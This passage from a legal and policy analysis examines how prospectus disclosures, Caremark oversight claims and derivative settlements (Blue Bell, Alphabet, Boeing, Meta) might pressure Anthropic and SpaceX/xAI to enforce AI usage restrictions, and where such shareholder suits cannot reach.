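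Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the prospectus also lists the political consequences Anthropic's opinions could have: investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic said it expected to continue its political activity, and did not offer to keep quiet to protect the share price. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes passages in which the company admits that regulation it supports could slow its own growth.

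In one of those passages, Anthropic said that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny and could hold it to stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors". So it believes its openness has already worked against it, even before any shareholder sues. A lab that cared less about its reputation for openness would probably publish less.

Anthropic disclosed on the cover page that its directors must balance profit against its mission, so investors cannot say they bought the shares believing that profit always came first. If Mowshowitz is right that the company understated how much it would give up for safety, a very large sacrifice could lead investors to claim that Anthropic had misled them. The disclosure would make that claim hard to win, but a board could avoid the dispute by not making the sacrifice.

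### What SpaceX told investors about xAI

SpaceX's warnings about Grok are mainly about harm that xAI's products had allegedly caused and the legal trouble that followed. Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now* quotes the company's warning that some Grok features could produce "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". SpaceX also disclosed that authorities in the United States and abroad were investigating claims that people had used its tools to make sexual deepfakes of minors.

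OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) reports that the company had already set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court. SpaceX also warned that it might lose access to some markets because of the inquiries, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). These are costs of weak restrictions that return to the company (L), so even a shareholder who cares only about profit has a reason to want tighter rules on sexual images.

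SpaceX says in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it may have no insight into, or control over, how others use its AI. It adds that people "have in the past used, and may in the future use" it for improper purposes, including cyberattacks and threats to people's safety. This disclosure is honest about the limits of enforcement, and it leaves investors with very few statements to challenge as false when more misuse comes to light.

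SpaceX depends on government customers far more than Anthropic does. About a fifth of its 2025 revenue came from US federal agencies. It warned that governments might hesitate to buy its satellite or defence services if they thought SpaceX could restrict access for political or policy reasons. It also warned that some customers might avoid a company that looks too close to the US military. Only the first warning is a financial argument against use restrictions, but it concerns a large amount of revenue that SpaceX already earns, while the loss of customers over military ties is speculative.

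Investors can also complain about what a prospectus leaves out. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports on a complaint from SOC Investment Group, which also campaigned at Amazon. SOC wrote that SpaceX had not mentioned Musk's statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures, and it wanted to know whether xAI's assets had lost value. The departures could also weaken enforcement of xAI's usage restrictions if safety staff were among those who left, but SOC's complaint was about accounting. SpaceX bans class actions and jury trials for shareholders who want to sue over such an omission.

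### Directors who ignore a serious risk

Shareholders can use a derivative suit to hold directors liable for neglect that lets a company cause serious harm. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a Delaware judge said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. They also may not knowingly ignore warning signs. The judge called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on, and plaintiffs almost never won with it over the next two decades.

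*Marchand v. Barnhill* made shareholder claims that directors had failed in their oversight more realistic in 2019. In 2015, a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream, killed three people. Managers had received reports of listeria for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no procedure for hearing about the subject, and its minutes showed no regular discussion of it. Delaware's supreme court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food. The directors could not use the managers' safety programme as a defence. The case settled for a reported $60 million.

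Safety is mission critical at Anthropic. The company said in its prospectus that any safety incident, "actual or perceived", could seriously damage the business, and a plaintiff would cite that statement against the board. Anthropic's directors therefore have a strong reason to demand regular reports on dangerous misuse. Breaching this oversight duty also carries a harsher penalty than breaching the duty to balance interests under benefit-corporation law, because a *Caremark* violation counts as bad faith and a charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for it.

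Shareholders can demand company records to look for evidence. Under Delaware law, they must have a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing, and some credible reason to suspect it. A detailed newspaper report might provide that reason. Blue Bell's shareholder used this right to obtain the records that revealed the board's silence. A 2025 amendment mostly limits such demands to formal documents, such as minutes and papers that the board received, so shareholders usually can't get employees' messages. If Anthropic's managers exempted a customer without telling the board, the minutes would contain nothing about it. That absence could help prove that no reporting system existed, but the shareholder would first need to learn about the exemption from someone else.

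*Caremark* is also seriously limited as a way to enforce use restrictions, because it concerns obedience to the law. SolarWinds' shareholders sued its directors for neglecting cybersecurity before the hack. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in 2022, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law. He thought the board's oversight was poor but not in bad faith. A lab's own ban on autonomous weapons isn't law, so directors who let managers ignore it would risk liability only if the resulting sale was illegal or the lab had lied about its policy.

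### What settlements have changed

Shareholders rarely take these cases to a final judgment, so they win most of what they get through settlements. In 2025 Alphabet settled a derivative suit by pension funds that accused its leaders of exposing the company to antitrust penalties by ignoring competition law. Alphabet denied wrongdoing but agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. It will also create a board committee for risk and compliance, a group of senior executives who report on the subject to chief executive Sundar Pichai, and a group of product managers and compliance specialists. It must keep these changes for at least four years.

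$50 million a year is small for Alphabet, about 0.014% of its 2024 revenue of $350 billion. The new committees matter more, because Page and Brin control Alphabet's votes and could have defeated any shareholder proposal for them. If the same changes were applied to AI misuse, they would strengthen restrictions under the enforcement test and, during the four years, slightly under the repeal test. But Alphabet did not have to give up any product or customer.

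Better oversight may achieve little, as Boeing's settlement shows. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors for having no proper system to monitor aircraft safety. Under a 2021 settlement, the directors' insurers agreed to pay Boeing $237.5 million, and the company agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and appoint an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. One accident can't prove that the reforms failed, but Boeing had strong reasons to improve and still missed a basic fault. Misuse on a customer's classified network would be much harder for an AI lab to detect than missing bolts were for Boeing.

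Meta's directors settled a similar case in 2025 for $190 million. Shareholders had accused them of letting Facebook violate a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, which later fined the company $5 billion. The fine made the suit valuable because shareholders could point to a large financial loss as well as a broken agreement. They can usually point to neither when a lab breaks only its own policy.

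### Uses that lawsuits cannot reach

Shareholders have no fraud claim if a lab sells a lawful but harmful service and describes it accurately. xAI accepted any lawful military use of its models. If an army uses Grok to choose targets within the law, xAI's investors can't claim it deceived them, and its directors have not ignored a legal duty. Anthropic would take a much greater legal risk if it secretly did the same, because it has publicly said it refuses to. Pressure from securities law therefore rises with the strictness of a lab's promises, starting from almost none for labs that promise nothing.

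These suits also fail when the harm costs the company nothing. Suppose a government uses a model to identify its critics, and the share price rises on news of the contract. Nobody who bought the shares has a loss to recover, and a derivative suit would fail because the company gained. Chakravorti makes a similar complaint about the prospectus, in which a company must warn investors about harm to other people only if that harm could hurt the business. The people whom the government identifies would have to rely on privacy law, human rights law or the courts of their own country, if those courts will hear them.
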